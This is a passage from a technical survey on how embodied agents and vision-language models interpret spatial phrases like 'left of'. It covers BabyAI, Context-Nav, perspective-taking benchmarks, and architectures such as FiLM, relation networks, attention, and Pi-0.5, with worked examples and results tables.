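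The current library makes this easier. According to the Farama Foundation, each observation in the location levels also contains the agent's heading as one of four values. An agent that remembered its first heading could subtract it from the current one to find how far it had turned. But the network in Facebook's code takes only the image and the text, and its optional memory records only what it has seen. In the room above, the agent sees one ball two cells straight ahead whether it turns left or right, so a network that sometimes chose its turns at random could not tell which ball it was facing.

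The early checker also mishandles instructions with several parts. It updates the agent's heading at the start of each part but keeps measuring positions from the cell where the episode started. For example, the instruction in the room with the two boxes might be "pick up the red ball, then go to the box on your left". The ball lies against the bottom wall, so the agent can pick it up from three sides.

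| Where the agent stands to pick up the ball | Its heading then | Boxes "on your left" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above the ball | Down the page | The purple box |
| To the left of the ball | Right | Both boxes |
| To the right of the ball | Left | Neither box |

So the number of qualifying objects, k, is 1, 2 or 0 depending on how the agent approached the ball, and when k is 0 the agent can no longer complete the task. This looks like an accident of the code, but people face a similar question when they follow directions. After "go down the corridor, then take the door on your left", most listeners would use their heading at the end of the corridor, and BabyAI's starting frame would give the wrong door.

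### When the speaker's viewpoint is unknown

In a real building, instructions often relate objects to each other, as in "the chair to the left of the table", but the agent may not know where the speaker was looking from. Context-Nav, Jang and Kim's agent, therefore checks whether the description would be true from at least one viewpoint.

The agent has a colour and depth camera and builds a map as it moves. It compares the full description with each image, projects the similarity scores onto the map, and heads for the highest-scoring edge of the explored area. When it detects an object of the right category, it checks the object's colour and shape with a VLM, then uses geometry to check the object's surroundings. It stops only if both checks succeed.

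A language model turns the description of the surroundings into at most six relations, each consisting of a reference object, a target and one of seven relation words. The target must be in the same room as at least one of the named objects and within 3 metres of it on foot. The agent checks this on a map that shows only walls, because furniture on the map would make one room look like two. It then tries out viewpoints around the midpoint between the reference object and the target, and around the centre of all the objects involved. Around each, it places 24 evenly spaced viewpoints on each of four circles, with radii of 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 metres.

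From a viewpoint v, the agent imagines facing the reference object r. The angle of that line of sight is

ψ = atan2(r_y − v_y, r_x − v_x),

and the two axes are

u_x = (cos ψ, sin ψ) and u_y = (−sin ψ, cos ψ).

The first points straight ahead and the second to the viewer's left. Any point q then has the coordinates

x̃(q) = (q − v) · u_x and ỹ(q) = (q − v) · u_y,

which are its distance ahead of the viewer and its distance to the left of the line of sight. The relation words become tests on these numbers, with t for the target:

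| Relation | Test |
| --- | --- |
| left | ỹ(t) − ỹ(r) ≥ 0.15 m |
| right | ỹ(r) − ỹ(t) ≥ 0.15 m |
| front | t is within 25° of the line of sight, and x̃(t) ≤ x̃(r) − 0.15 m |
| behind | t is within 25° of the line of sight, and x̃(t) ≥ x̃(r) + 0.15 m |
| near | t and r are at most 2 m apart |
| above | t is at least 0.15 m higher than r |
| below | t is at least 0.15 m lower than r |

Context-Nav accepts the candidate if at least one viewpoint, in the same room as all the objects, satisfies every relation at once.

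### What "left of" rules out

Put a table at (0, 0) and a chair at (1, 0). From the viewpoint (0.5, −2), the table is up ahead and slightly to the left. The line of sight has length √(0.5² + 2²) ≈ 2.06, which gives u_y ≈ (−0.97, −0.24). The chair's offset from the viewpoint is (0.5, 2), so

ỹ(t) ≈ 0.5 × (−0.97) + 2 × (−0.24) ≈ −0.97.

The chair is 97 centimetres to the *right* of the table. From (0.5, 2), on the other side, the same calculation gives +0.97, so the chair is to the left. Both points are among those Context-Nav tries, since they lie 2 metres from the midpoint, so it would accept this chair as both "the chair to the left of the table" and "the chair to the right of the table".

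That holds for practically any two objects more than 15 centimetres apart. A wall can help by removing the viewpoints on one side, but only if it is very close to the objects. In this example, the nearest viewpoints on the far side are 21 centimetres from the line through the two objects, so a wall half a metre behind the table and chair would not remove them. Nobody could comfortably stand there, but the published rule requires only that a viewpoint be in the room.

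A second relation helps much more. For example, if we add a window at (0, 3) and a second chair at (−1, 0), the instruction could be "the chair to the left of the table and in front of the window".

| Chair | Viewpoint | Left of the table? | In front of the window? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | (0.5, −2) | no | yes |
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 2) | yes | no |
| (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −2) | yes | yes |

For the chair at (1, 0), "left of the table" is true only from the window's side of the table, and "in front of the window" is true only from the opposite side. No sampled viewpoint makes both relations true, so the agent rejects that chair and accepts the one at (−1, 0). If the agent had tested the relations separately, allowing a different viewpoint for each, it would have accepted both chairs.

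The method assumes the relative frame throughout. None of the seven tests uses the direction a sofa or a person faces, so the agent cannot represent "on the man's own left". This suits the benchmarks, where the descriptions are mostly captions of a camera's view of the target, but it might suit people less well. The method also treats "below" inconsistently. Under the language model's instructions, when a caption gives positions within the picture, an object lower in the frame is below one that is higher up, but the geometric test compares heights above the floor. A footstool in the foreground appears lower in a picture than an armchair behind it, but the two might be at about the same height, in which case the agent would reject the right footstool.

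### Does the relation check help?

Jang and Kim tested Context-Nav on CoIN-Bench, described in the previous section, and on InstanceNav, a set of 1,000 searches for objects in six categories. The table shows Context-Nav's success rates next to those of the best competing agent. PSL is a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and AIUTA is the agent that asks the user questions.

| Test | Context-Nav | Best competitor |
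| --- | --- | --- |
| InstanceNav | 26.2% | 26.0% (PSL) |
| InstanceNav, stopping within 25 cm and 500 steps | 21.2% | 18.0% (PSL) |
| CoIN-Bench, familiar categories | 13.5% | 8.8% (PSL) |
| CoIN-Bench, synonyms | 20.3% | 14.4% (AIUTA) |
| CoIN-Bench, new categories | 11.3% | 6.7% (AIUTA) |

Under the usual rules, Context-Nav's lead on InstanceNav is two episodes in a thousand, which is effectively a tie. It also took longer routes there. Its score on SPL, which gives less credit for successes reached by a detour, was 9.1%, against 11.4% for an agent called UniGoal and 10.2% for PSL. Context-Nav has a clear lead on CoIN-Bench, where every search includes distractors from the same category as the target, as one would expect from an agent that uses surroundings to tell similar objects apart. It achieved this without any training on the task.

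To see which parts mattered, Jang and Kim removed them one at a time and repeated the 359 searches with synonyms.

| Version | Success rate | SPL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete agent | 20.3% | 10.9% |
| No check of colour and shape | 12.5% | 7.7% |
| No check of relations | 12.0% | 8.4% |
| No VLM check of the object's category | 11.1% | 7.1% |
| Goes to the nearest unexplored area, ignoring the description | 10.6% | 4.6% |

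Without the relation check, the agent found about 30 fewer targets, a drop too large to attribute to chance. The check requires the named objects to be in the same room as the target. It also tests "near", "above" and "below", which don't depend on where the viewer stands, and tests "left", "right", "front" and "behind" from the sampled viewpoints. But Jang and Kim didn't try removing only the viewpoints. Since a lone "left of" excludes so little, I expect much of the gain comes from requiring a bed in the room when the description mentions a bed.

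Describing the target's surroundings also helps the agent search, before it has anything to check. The agent succeeded 13.7% of the time when it searched using only the category name. Adding the target's own attributes raised this to 16.7%, and adding the surroundings raised it to 20.3%. But when BLIP-2 replaced an image model adapted to long descriptions, the full description did slightly worse than the attributes alone (16.4% against 17.8%).

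Checking viewpoints geometrically takes 0.4 milliseconds, while each question to the VLM takes about half a second. However, the geometric check can't test a relation until the agent has seen the reference object. If Context-Nav has found a candidate but hasn't seen every named object in the room, it goes once to the nearest unexplored part of that room before returning to its usual search. Jang and Kim still list missed or never-seen reference objects among the main causes of failure, along with faulty maps and descriptions that fit several objects.

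### Can vision-language models change viewpoint?

Context-Nav does its spatial reasoning with explicit coordinates. Tests so far suggest that VLMs, when given only a picture and a question, are much better at judging "left" as it appears in the picture than "left" from anyone else's point of view.

Wang and colleagues collected results on two multiple-choice tests, ViewSpatial-Bench and 3DSRBench. ViewSpatial-Bench has questions about directions, some from the camera's viewpoint and others from the viewpoint of a person in the scene. When the researchers withheld the pictures from a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its accuracy fell by 14.8 points on the camera questions but rose by 1.1 points on those from the person's viewpoint, so the pictures had not helped it answer the second kind.

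They attribute this to captions, which rarely specify a frame of reference. The millions of captions used to train a model include both "the bag is to the left of the man" and "the bag is to the right of the man" for the same kind of picture, and position in the image is the easiest pattern for the model to learn.

Their remedy, Allocentric Perceiver, takes the problem out of the model's hands:

1. Separate vision programs locate the objects and estimate their positions in three dimensions.
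2. The system puts the origin at the reference object and finds which way that object faces. For people it uses a program that estimates head direction, and for other things it takes a vote over several answers from the VLM. If the question says "standing at the table, facing the door", forward is the direction from the table to the door.
3. It converts every position p to p′ = Rᵀ(p − o), where o is the origin and the columns of R are the reference object's right, down and forward directions.
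4. The VLM receives the new coordinates as text, without the picture, and answers from those.

For the man and the bag, the offset p − o is one metre west. The man faces south, so west is to his right, and the bag's new coordinates are 1 metre to the right and 0 metres forward. To tell left from right, the model only has to check the sign of the first coordinate.

The table compares ViewSpatial-Bench questions about relative direction asked from the camera's viewpoint with the same kind of question asked from a person's. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

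| Model | Camera's viewpoint | Person's viewpoint | Person's viewpoint, with Allocentric Perceiver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.4% | 35.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 46.0% | 38.0% | 54.4% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 54.0% | 42.8% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 45.0% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.6% | 42.3% | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 57.5% | 50.5% | not tested |

Every model did 5 to 15 points worse from the person's viewpoint. Wang and colleagues' overall averages show a wider gap (61% versus 46% for GPT-5-mini), but their camera-based average includes questions such as which of two objects is closer to the camera. Those questions are easy for most models and have little to do with frames of reference.

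3DSRBench includes questions about what is on an object's own left, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o got 44.7% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.1% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 35.2%. Scoring well below chance takes a consistent wrong rule. The models are probably answering with the camera's left, which is the wrong side whenever the object faces the camera. With Allocentric Perceiver, GPT-4o scored 66.3%. GPT-5-mini without it scored 46.4%, although it got 81.3% on the matching questions about what is in *front* of an object. It can apparently tell which way things face, but goes wrong when it has to work out the sides from that.

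These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the leading models of late 2026 may well do better. Training specifically on spatial questions has given mixed results. One model trained this way, SenseNova-SI-1.1-7B, scored 11 points higher than the model it was built from on the other-centred questions, but 3 points lower on the camera-centred ones.

### Which reading counts as correct?

The questions in those tests specify whose viewpoint to use. *AlloEgo-VLM* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary instructions don't. The team asked several VLMs questions that mentioned no frame of reference and counted how often the answers didn't mention one either. This happened 99.3% of the time for GPT-4o and 94.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. People answer that way too, so these rates are less damning than they sound. When GPT-4o did name a frame, its answers were correct 66.7% of the time, but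 that score means very little. The percentages fit a test of 405 questions, which would mean that GPT-4o named a frame in only three answers and got two of them right.

Chen and colleagues trained three open models to describe a scene from both the viewer's and an object's point of view, for example as "left" in the picture and "right" from the sofa's point of view. They used about 4,000 examples and corrected 500 of them by hand. Another model rated the answers from 1 to 10 for similarity to the correct ones. For descriptions from the object's point of view, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 2.65 when its prompt gave only the answer format, 4.16 when the prompt explained the frames of reference in detail, and 6.25 after training. GPT-4o scored 5.91 with the detailed prompt.

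They then put the trained Qwen model on a simulated robot in an office and a hospital. The robot went to the reference object, took a picture, and had to choose between similar objects around it, as in "find the plant right of the sofa". Each figure below is the number of successes in ten trials with such ambiguous instructions.

| Reference object | Untrained model, format only | Untrained model, detailed prompt | Trained model |
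| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table with no front | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sofa facing the robot | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Chair facing the robot | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Chair facing left | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Person facing the robot | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Wheelchair facing away | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The large jump from 0 to 10 for the sofa depends on how the researchers marked the answers. They counted only the object-centred reading as correct, except for the table, where they accepted either reading. The untrained model presumably chose the plant to the right of the sofa *in the picture*, which many speakers would have meant. A robot that did this every time would be consistently following a different rule from the one the researchers marked as correct.

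The wheelchair shows the drawback of the other rule. It faced away from the robot, so its right and the robot's right were the same and the instruction was unambiguous. The untrained model succeeded every time and the trained one only half the time, apparently because the trained model estimated the wheelchair's orientation and sometimes got it wrong.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the trials with "from your perspective" added to the instruction. The untrained model with the detailed prompt then succeeded in 49 of 60 trials, as many as the trained model and two more than the trained model had managed without the phrase. The person remained difficult for all three versions, with three to five successes in ten. Since the instruction now specified the perspective, ambiguity about it cannot fully explain these failures. The researchers mention strong backlighting in that scene.

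## How a network combines the words with the image

Most of the networks below process the image the agent sees with a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the picture and produces a stack of grids called channels. Each channel responds to some visual pattern, and each cell of a grid corresponds to one region of the picture. These networks process the instruction with a recurrent network, which reads the words in order and produces a single list of numbers. The numbers in this list don't correspond to regions of the picture, but they have to change how the network treats particular regions.

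A toy example helps to compare the methods. Suppose the agent sees three objects and its network has four channels.

| Object | Red | Blue | Ball | Box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red ball | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue ball | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red box | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Real networks learn their channels, which are rarely this tidy.

### One weight per channel

The simplest method is to join the two lists end to end. In the Doom world of Chaplot and colleagues, the image network turns a picture of 300 by 168 pixels into 64 channels of 17 by 8 cells, or 8,704 numbers. The text network produces 256 numbers. The next layer then computes

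W_I x_I + W_L x_L + b,

where x_I is the flattened image and x_L the text. The text's contribution, W_L x_L, is the same whatever the picture shows. The word "red" can push a unit's total up or down, but it cannot directly make the red channel count for more. The network has to build that interaction in later layers.

Chaplot and colleagues replaced the joining step with **gated attention**. A small layer turns the text into one weight per channel,

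a = σ(W x_L + b),

where σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The network then multiplies every cell of channel c by the same weight:

M[c, i, j] = a_c · x_I[c, i, j].

The output has the same shape as the image features, 64 × 17 × 8. In the toy example, "red ball" might produce the weights 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. Adding up the weighted channels gives 1.8 for the red ball and 1.0 for each of the other two objects. Without the weights, all three would score 2.

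The researchers tested this on 70 instructions of the form "Go to the ...", such as "short green torch", "red object" and "largest object". They trained the agents on 55 and held back 15 that combined familiar words in new ways. In the easy setting, the agent always started in the same place, with the five objects in a row at fixed spots in front of it. In the medium setting, the objects stood at random spots within view. In the hard setting, the agent also started at a random spot, and the objects could be out of view. Each episode lasted at most 30 steps. The table gives success rates over 100 episodes for agents trained by reinforcement learning.

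| Setting | Instructions | Joined end to end | Gated attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | Familiar | 100% | 100% |
| Easy | New | 80% | 81% |
| Medium | Familiar | 80% | 89% |
| Medium | New | 54% | 75% |
| Hard | Familiar | 24% | 83% |
| Hard | New | 12% | 73% |

When the objects are always in the same five spots, joining the lists works as well as gating. In the hard setting, it does little better than walking to an object at random, even though both networks have the same memory layer. This is probably because the network that joins the lists has to learn what "red" means separately for each place in the picture, while the same gate applies everywhere.

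Chaplot and colleagues also looked at which weights were high for each instruction. Weight 36 was high for instructions about pillars, and weight 18 for instructions about armour. No weight was high for every instruction containing "object", which makes sense because that word doesn't rule anything out.

Sinha, B and colleagues (2018), in *Attention Based Natural Language Grounding by Navigating Virtual Environment*, tried a variant in the same Doom world. Their network turns the text into five lists of weights. For each list, it multiplies the channels by the weights and adds them up at every cell, which gives one map of the whole view. In the toy example, the weights 1, 0, 1, 0 produce a map with 2 at the red ball and 1 at the other two objects. The policy receives only these five maps instead of all 64 channels. In the hard setting, the variant succeeded on 86% of familiar instructions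 and 83% of new ones. In the team's own two-dimensional world, which has longer instructions, it reached 92% and gated attention only 50%, so results from Doom do not necessarily hold in other environments.

### A scale and a shift

Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, give the text more control. **FiLM**, short for feature-wise linear modulation, computes two numbers per channel from the text, a scale γ and a shift β, and applies them to every cell:

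FiLM(F_c) = γ_c F_c + β_c.

With 128 channels, the text supplies 256 numbers, a scale and a shift for each channel, regardless of the image's size. In Perez and colleagues' trained network, the scale ranged from −15 to 19, with a sharp peak at 0, where FiLM switches a channel off.

The shift is useful because networks usually follow it with a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a first FiLM layer scales the toy channels by 1, 0, 1, 0 for "red ball", and a convolution adds them up. The totals are 2, 1 and 1. If a second layer shifts them by −1, they become 1, 0 and 0, so only the red ball has a total above zero. For "ball", the first layer keeps just the ball channel, and the totals are 1, 1 and 0. The shift should then be 0, because a shift of −1 would leave no total above zero. The shift therefore has to depend on the instruction too.

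Perez and colleagues tested how much FiLM's extra freedom matters on CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated pictures of simple solids. The full version answered 97.4% of validation questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 95.9% when they limited the scale to between 0 and 1, as gated attention does, and to 96.9% when they removed the shift. These are small losses on an easy benchmark, but limiting the scale still increased the number of errors by more than half.

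BabyAI's standard network uses FiLM. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018), in *BabyAI*, note that gated attention is a special case: FiLM without the shift, applied only to the last image layer. At every step, their network does the following:

1. A convolutional network processes the 7 × 7 × 3 view.
2. A recurrent network turns the instruction into a list of numbers (128 in the small version).
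3. Two FiLM layers use that list to scale and shift the image channels.
4. A memory layer combines the result with what it stored at earlier steps. It holds 128 numbers in the small version and 2,048 in the large one.
5. One output layer gives a probability for each action, and another estimates the reward still to come.

*BabyAI 1.1*, from Mila, made a few changes to how the network processes the image, with large effects. The original network used pooling early on, which merges neighbouring cells by keeping only the largest value. Without pooling, the agent needed 743,000 training episodes instead of 1,797,000 to solve the level with instructions like "pick up the ball on your left". Exact positions clearly help, but location language is not the whole reason, because the saving was proportionally even larger on a level with no location words (381,000 episodes instead of 1,311,000). With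 all the changes and a million demonstrations per level, the new network scored 100% on both levels that add location phrases to single commands, and 90.4% on the hardest level, up from 77%. Each of these percentages comes from one training run.

### Can channel weights compare two objects?

In a row of three cells containing ball A, a box and ball B, the phrase "the ball left of the box" refers to A. Both balls have the same features, 1 in the ball channel and 0 in the box channel. A FiLM layer turns the ball channel into γ + β at both balls. No choice of γ and β can separate them, because the layer applies the same numbers at every cell and its output there doesn't depend on neighbouring cells. Gated attention has the same limitation. Channel weights can select "red" and "ball", which describe a single object, but they alone cannot represent "left of the box", which relates two objects.

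The reply is that a FiLM layer never works alone. Convolutions usually look at a cell together with its neighbours. One filter could compute

ball(here) + box(one cell to the right) − 1,

with negative results set to zero. It gives 1 at ball A and 0 at ball B. A mirror-image filter that looks one cell to the left gives 0 at A and 1 at B. The convolution has now made both comparisons without using any words, and the next FiLM layer only has to keep the channel that fits the instruction. A filter of 3 by 3 cells sees one cell in each direction, so objects further apart need more layers or a later layer that reads the whole view.

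The network can also use each cell's position. Perez and colleagues add two channels that contain each cell's horizontal and vertical coordinates, from −1 to 1. In BabyAI, the agent always stands in the middle column of its view, so these coordinates are enough to interpret "on your left" until the agent turns or moves.

Perez and colleagues also tried a version without these aids, with no coordinates and only filters that cover a single cell. It still answered 95.3% of the CLEVR questions correctly. This doesn't necessarily contradict the argument about ball A and ball B, because the image features came from a large network that others had trained on photographs. Each cell's features already contained information about its surroundings, so much of the comparing could have happened before the words came in.

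So a FiLM network can represent relations between objects, but whether it learns them is less certain. Kuhnle, Xie and Copestake (2018), in *How clever is the FiLM model, and how clever can it be?*, trained one to judge whether statements about coloured shapes were true. It reached 100% accuracy on statements like "There is a red square". On relational statements, such as "A red cross is to the left of a yellow shape", it reached 50.6% after 500,000 examples, which is no better than guessing. When every picture contained only two objects, it reached about 85%. When it was trained on the two-object pictures first and the crowded ones afterwards, it reached about 95% on the crowded ones.

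The network therefore had the capacity to do the task but had difficulty learning it. Mixing the two kinds of picture evenly also gave about 95%, but with 45% or 60% easy pictures, the network went back to guessing.

### Scoring pairs of places

A **relation network** builds the comparison into its structure by looking at places two at a time. Yang, Lan and Narasimhan (2020), in *Robust and Interpretable Grounding of Spatial References with Relation Networks*, designed one that produces a score for every cell i of a map. For each neighbouring cell j it computes

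r_ij = f(φ_i, φ_j, l_ij),

where φ_i and φ_j describe the contents of the two cells and l_ij encodes where j lies relative to i. The score of cell i is its best pair:

Z_i = max_j r_ij.

The function f is a small neural network whose weights are computed from the text, so each instruction produces a different f. In the main test world, a map of 10 by 10 cells, seven numbers describe each cell. f takes the numbers for two cells and one number for their relative location, which makes 15 inputs. Its layers have 10, 10 and 1 units, so 150 + 100 + 10 = 260 weights must be computed from the text.

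For "the ball left of the box", f might learn to add 1 if cell i holds a ball, 1 if cell j holds a box and 1 if j lies to the right of i, and then subtract 2. Ball A scores 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. Ball B scores 0 because the box is not to its right. Comparing pairs of neighbours is not enough for phrases like "the westernmost rock", so the network adds two maps, one increasing steadily across the grid and the other down it, and weights each according to the text.

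The strongest competing method used the text to create a single 3 by 3 convolution filter. The table compares the two methods after reinforcement learning in PuddleWorld, where the agent walks to a described cell, and in a set of tasks about arranging blocks. Policy quality is the agent's reward relative to the best possible reward, and distance is how many cells from the goal the agent ended up.

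| Task | Quality: filter | Quality: relation network | Distance: filter | Distance: relation network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PuddleWorld, goal near a landmark | 0.89 | 0.91 | 2.03 | 2.10 |
| PuddleWorld, goal described by the whole map | 0.91 | 0.93 | 3.80 | 4.23 |
| Blocks | 0.74 | 0.84 | 3.94 | 3.79 |

The relation network is clearly better only on the blocks. In PuddleWorld it earns slightly more reward but ends slightly further from the goal.

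The evidence for the relation network is stronger on robustness. Yang and colleagues added up to ten objects of kinds that had never appeared in training. In PuddleWorld, the relation network's distance from the goal grew by about 30%, while the filter's grew by more than 45%. On the blocks, policy quality fell by about 40% for the relation network and by more than 80% for the filter. This is probably because the relation network takes the maximum over pairs of objects, so a strange object changes a cell's score only if it forms a higher-scoring pair than the correct one, whereas a filter adds up everything it covers.

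The advantage reversed when the input was a picture instead of a grid of symbols. When the researchers added patches of random noise to the picture, the relation network's performance fell more than its competitor's. They attribute this to the convolution that first shrinks the picture, which blurs objects together before the network can pair them.

All of these maps were fully visible, so the experiments do not test an agent that has to search. The network compares only adjacent cells, so it would handle phrases like "three above the easternmost star" poorly. Comparing all pairs of cells removes that limit but takes much more computation. BabyAI's 49 visible cells form 2,352 ordered pairs, and doubling the width and height of the view multiplies that number by about 16.

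### Letting every part consult every other

**Attention** also compares pairs, but the network learns how much each pair matters. It works on a sequence of tokens, which are lists of numbers that each represent a word, a patch of image or something else. Every token produces a query, a key and a value. The network compares one token's query with all the keys, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

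softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the length of a key. Suppose a token's scaled scores for three image patches are 3 for a plate, 1 for a cup and 0 for bare table. The weights are then 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and what the token takes from the image is mostly plate.

*Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) compared attention with FiLM and an older relation network whose weights do not depend on the text. In the attention model, attention ran in both directions between words and grid cells. The agent saw a complete 6 by 6 grid and had to follow instructions with phrases like "a blue square north of a red circle". Each grid also contained distractors, such as a blue square north of some other circle, so the agent had to use the relation to identify the target. It succeeded only if its sequence of actions was exactly right.

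| What was new in the test | FiLM | Relation network | Attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing but the layout | 88.9% | 85.2% | 94.7% |
| Red squares, as target or reference object | 50.7% | 38.6% | 64.4% |
| Green squares paired with blue circles | 88.8% | 85.7% | 94.9% |
| Yellow squares as the target | 10.8% | 4.9% | 49.6% |
| Targets north of the reference object | 76.2% | 79.9% | 59.3% |
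| Targets south-west of the reference object | 75.1% | 80.9% | 49.5% |

Attention between words and cells raises scores whenever the new element is an object but lowers them when it is a direction. When the researchers removed this attention, the last two scores rose to 86.3% and 87.1%, while the score for yellow squares fell to 10.8%. The full model scored about 95% on familiar directions, so it seems to have overfitted to the directions in its training data. A more flexible way of combining words and image also gives a network more ways to learn the wrong rule.

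### Inside a vision-language-action model

Most current VLAs use attention throughout. One example is Pi-0.5, a model from the grocery test described earlier. Black, Brown and colleagues built it at the company Physical Intelligence and describe it in *π0.5* (2025). Someone might tell a robot running this model to "put away the dishes".

The system cuts each camera image into patches, and a vision encoder turns each patch into a token. The words become tokens as well. The model also receives the robot's configuration, such as its joint angles and gripper position.

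The image and instruction tokens pass through a large network that started out as an ordinary VLM with 3 billion parameters. In every layer, image patches and words of the instruction can attend to each other, so the tokens for a patch of plate and for the word "dishes" can each pick up information from the other. In BabyAI's network, the words affect how the image is processed at only two points.

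**Writing a subtask.** The model first outputs text, for example "pick up the plate". If o is the current observation, ℓ the instruction, ℓ̂ the subtask and a the actions, the model splits its policy into two factors:

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) · π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ).

The actions depend on the subtask but not on the original instruction, so the subtask has to contain every detail that matters. If the instruction was "pick up the plate on the left" and the subtask is only "pick up the plate", the part that moves the arm has no way to recover "on the left".

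**Starting from noise.** The model produces movements with a smaller set of weights called the action expert. In the predecessor model, Pi-0, the action expert had 300 million parameters, according to *π0* (2024). *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of the inner workings of several VLAs, reports that the Pi-0.5 version has 18 layers and produces 50 actions at a time. Each action has seven numbers: three for the gripper's change in position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. The action expert begins with 350 random numbers, seven for each of the 50 actions.

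**Turning the noise into actions.** Each of the 50 rough actions becomes a token that attends to the image, the subtask and the other actions. The expert outputs a direction v in which to change the numbers, the system takes a small step that way, and the process repeats:

A ← A + δ · v(A, o, ℓ̂).

This method is called **flow matching**. Suppose one of the random numbers is 0.8 and the right movement is 0.2. The expert should then output −0.6, and ten steps of size δ = 0.1 bring 0.8 down to 0.2. The robot carries out actions from the finished set, takes new pictures and starts again. It updates the subtask less often than the actions.

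A network that predicts the movement directly can fail when there is more than one correct way to follow an instruction. Suppose the instruction is "pick up a ball", with one ball on the left and one on the right. Some demonstrations go left and others go right, so a network trained to minimise its average squared error would aim between them and grasp nothing. Flow matching avoids this because some random starting points lead to the left ball and others to the right one.

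This design is still common, but the repeated steps take time. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (October 2026) proposes starting from the robot's most recent actions instead of from noise.

The formula above has a more basic drawback for an agent with a limited view, because Pi-0.5's policy depends only on the current observation o, while the task requires the whole history. The robot's cameras show several views at once, but the definition gives it no way to remember a cup it saw a minute ago in another room. The connections between words and patches also don't guarantee that the model uses the words. Researchers have tested whether it does by cutting those connections.

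### Detecting first, matching afterwards

Another approach divides the work into stages. A parser or language model extracts the object and its relations from the text, a detector lists the candidates, and a third program checks them. Context-Nav works this way and uses handwritten geometric rules to check the candidates.

The checking stage can also be a trained network. Chen, Guhur and colleagues (2022), in *Language Conditioned Spatial Relation Reasoning for 3D Object Grounding*, apply attention to a list of objects found in a three-dimensional scan. For every pair of objects they compute five numbers,

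f_ij = [d, sin θ_h, cos θ_h, sin θ_v, cos θ_v],

where d is the distance between the objects and θ_h and θ_v are the horizontal and vertical angles of the line between them. The sentence and object i together produce five weights g_i, and the product g_i · f_ij measures how relevant object j's location is. The network multiplies the ordinary attention term by σ(g_i · f_ij) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

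For example, an instruction might mention "the backpack farthest from the piano" when one backpack is 1 metre from the piano and another is 4 metres away. If the piano's weights are (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), only distance counts, and the factors are σ(1) = 0.73 and σ(4) = 0.98. If the two backpacks look alike, the nearer one gets 43% of their combined attention and the farther one gets 57%. Several such layers and several sets of weights can strengthen the preference for the farther one. For "left of", the network would put its weight on the horizontal angle.

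When the researchers supplied the true list of objects, this method beat the best earlier one by 9.3 and 8.3 percentage points on two benchmarks. On a third, where every method had to work from the same automatically detected objects, it led by 4.5 points. The program that named the objects was right only 61.9% of the time, and even perfect reasoning about location cannot make up for a wrong label.

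### Separate modules or one network?

Networks built from parts that match the sentence are older than VLAs. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) tested networks on questions like "Is there an A left of a B?" about pictures of scattered letters and digits. In the hardest version, each character named first in a question had only one partner in training, and the test used all the other partners. FiLM got 34.7% of these test questions wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong. It got fewer than 1% wrong when it was trained on all the pairs. A network with one module for A, one for B and a third that combined them solved every version.

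However, the researchers had connected the modules by hand. When they let the network learn the arrangement, it often learned a worse one, such as a simple chain, and then failed on the hardest version. Modules help when the designer already knows the structure of the instructions.

Most of the recent evidence for modules comes from systems in the earlier sections. OBEYED-VLA (2025) and Allocentric Perceiver (2026) improved large trained models by moving one job into a separate module. OBEYED-VLA moved the choice of objects, and Allocentric Perceiver moved the geometry. Context-Nav (2026) beat trained agents on CoIN-Bench. A modular system is also easier to repair, because one can check the list of candidates to see whether the detector or the matching went wrong.

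The argument for end-to-end training, in which a single network learns the whole path from pixels and words to actions, is that nobody can list all the modules in advance. Context-Nav, for example, can check only seven relation words. Perez and colleagues found a similar limit when they moved from CLEVR's automatically generated questions to questions written by people. After extra training, FiLM answered 75.9% of the human-written questions correctly, while a system that assembled modules from a fixed inventory answered 66.6%, even though that system had also learned from step-by-step solutions to the original questions.

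Black and colleagues make the same argument about robots. They argue that systems with separate grasp prediction and planning can pick up objects in unfamiliar homes but don't readily extend to everything a household robot should do. Their model, Pi-0.5, cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data, in tasks lasting 10 to 15 minutes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of its examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, such as other robots and captioned web images. A single network can learn from all of these at once, whereas a separate grasp planner gains nothing from captions. On a smaller scale, AlloEgo-VLM (2026) improved a VLM's handling of other viewpoints through training alone, though not for every object.

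None of these results compares the two designs on the same task with the same training data. OBEYED-VLA achieved its large gain with VLAs whose extra training had never included a cluttered table, and Pi-0.5 succeeded at housework rather than at telling five similar plates apart. Modules have worked best when the instruction singles out one object among several, while end-to-end training has worked best when the movements are long and varied.

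Navigation research split in a similar way earlier. *Building Intelligent Autonomous Navigation Agents* (Chaplot, 2021) uses end-to-end learning for short tasks like the one in Doom, and separate modules with an explicit map for long tasks, where the agent has to explore and remember what it has seen.

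## Finding a target that is out of view

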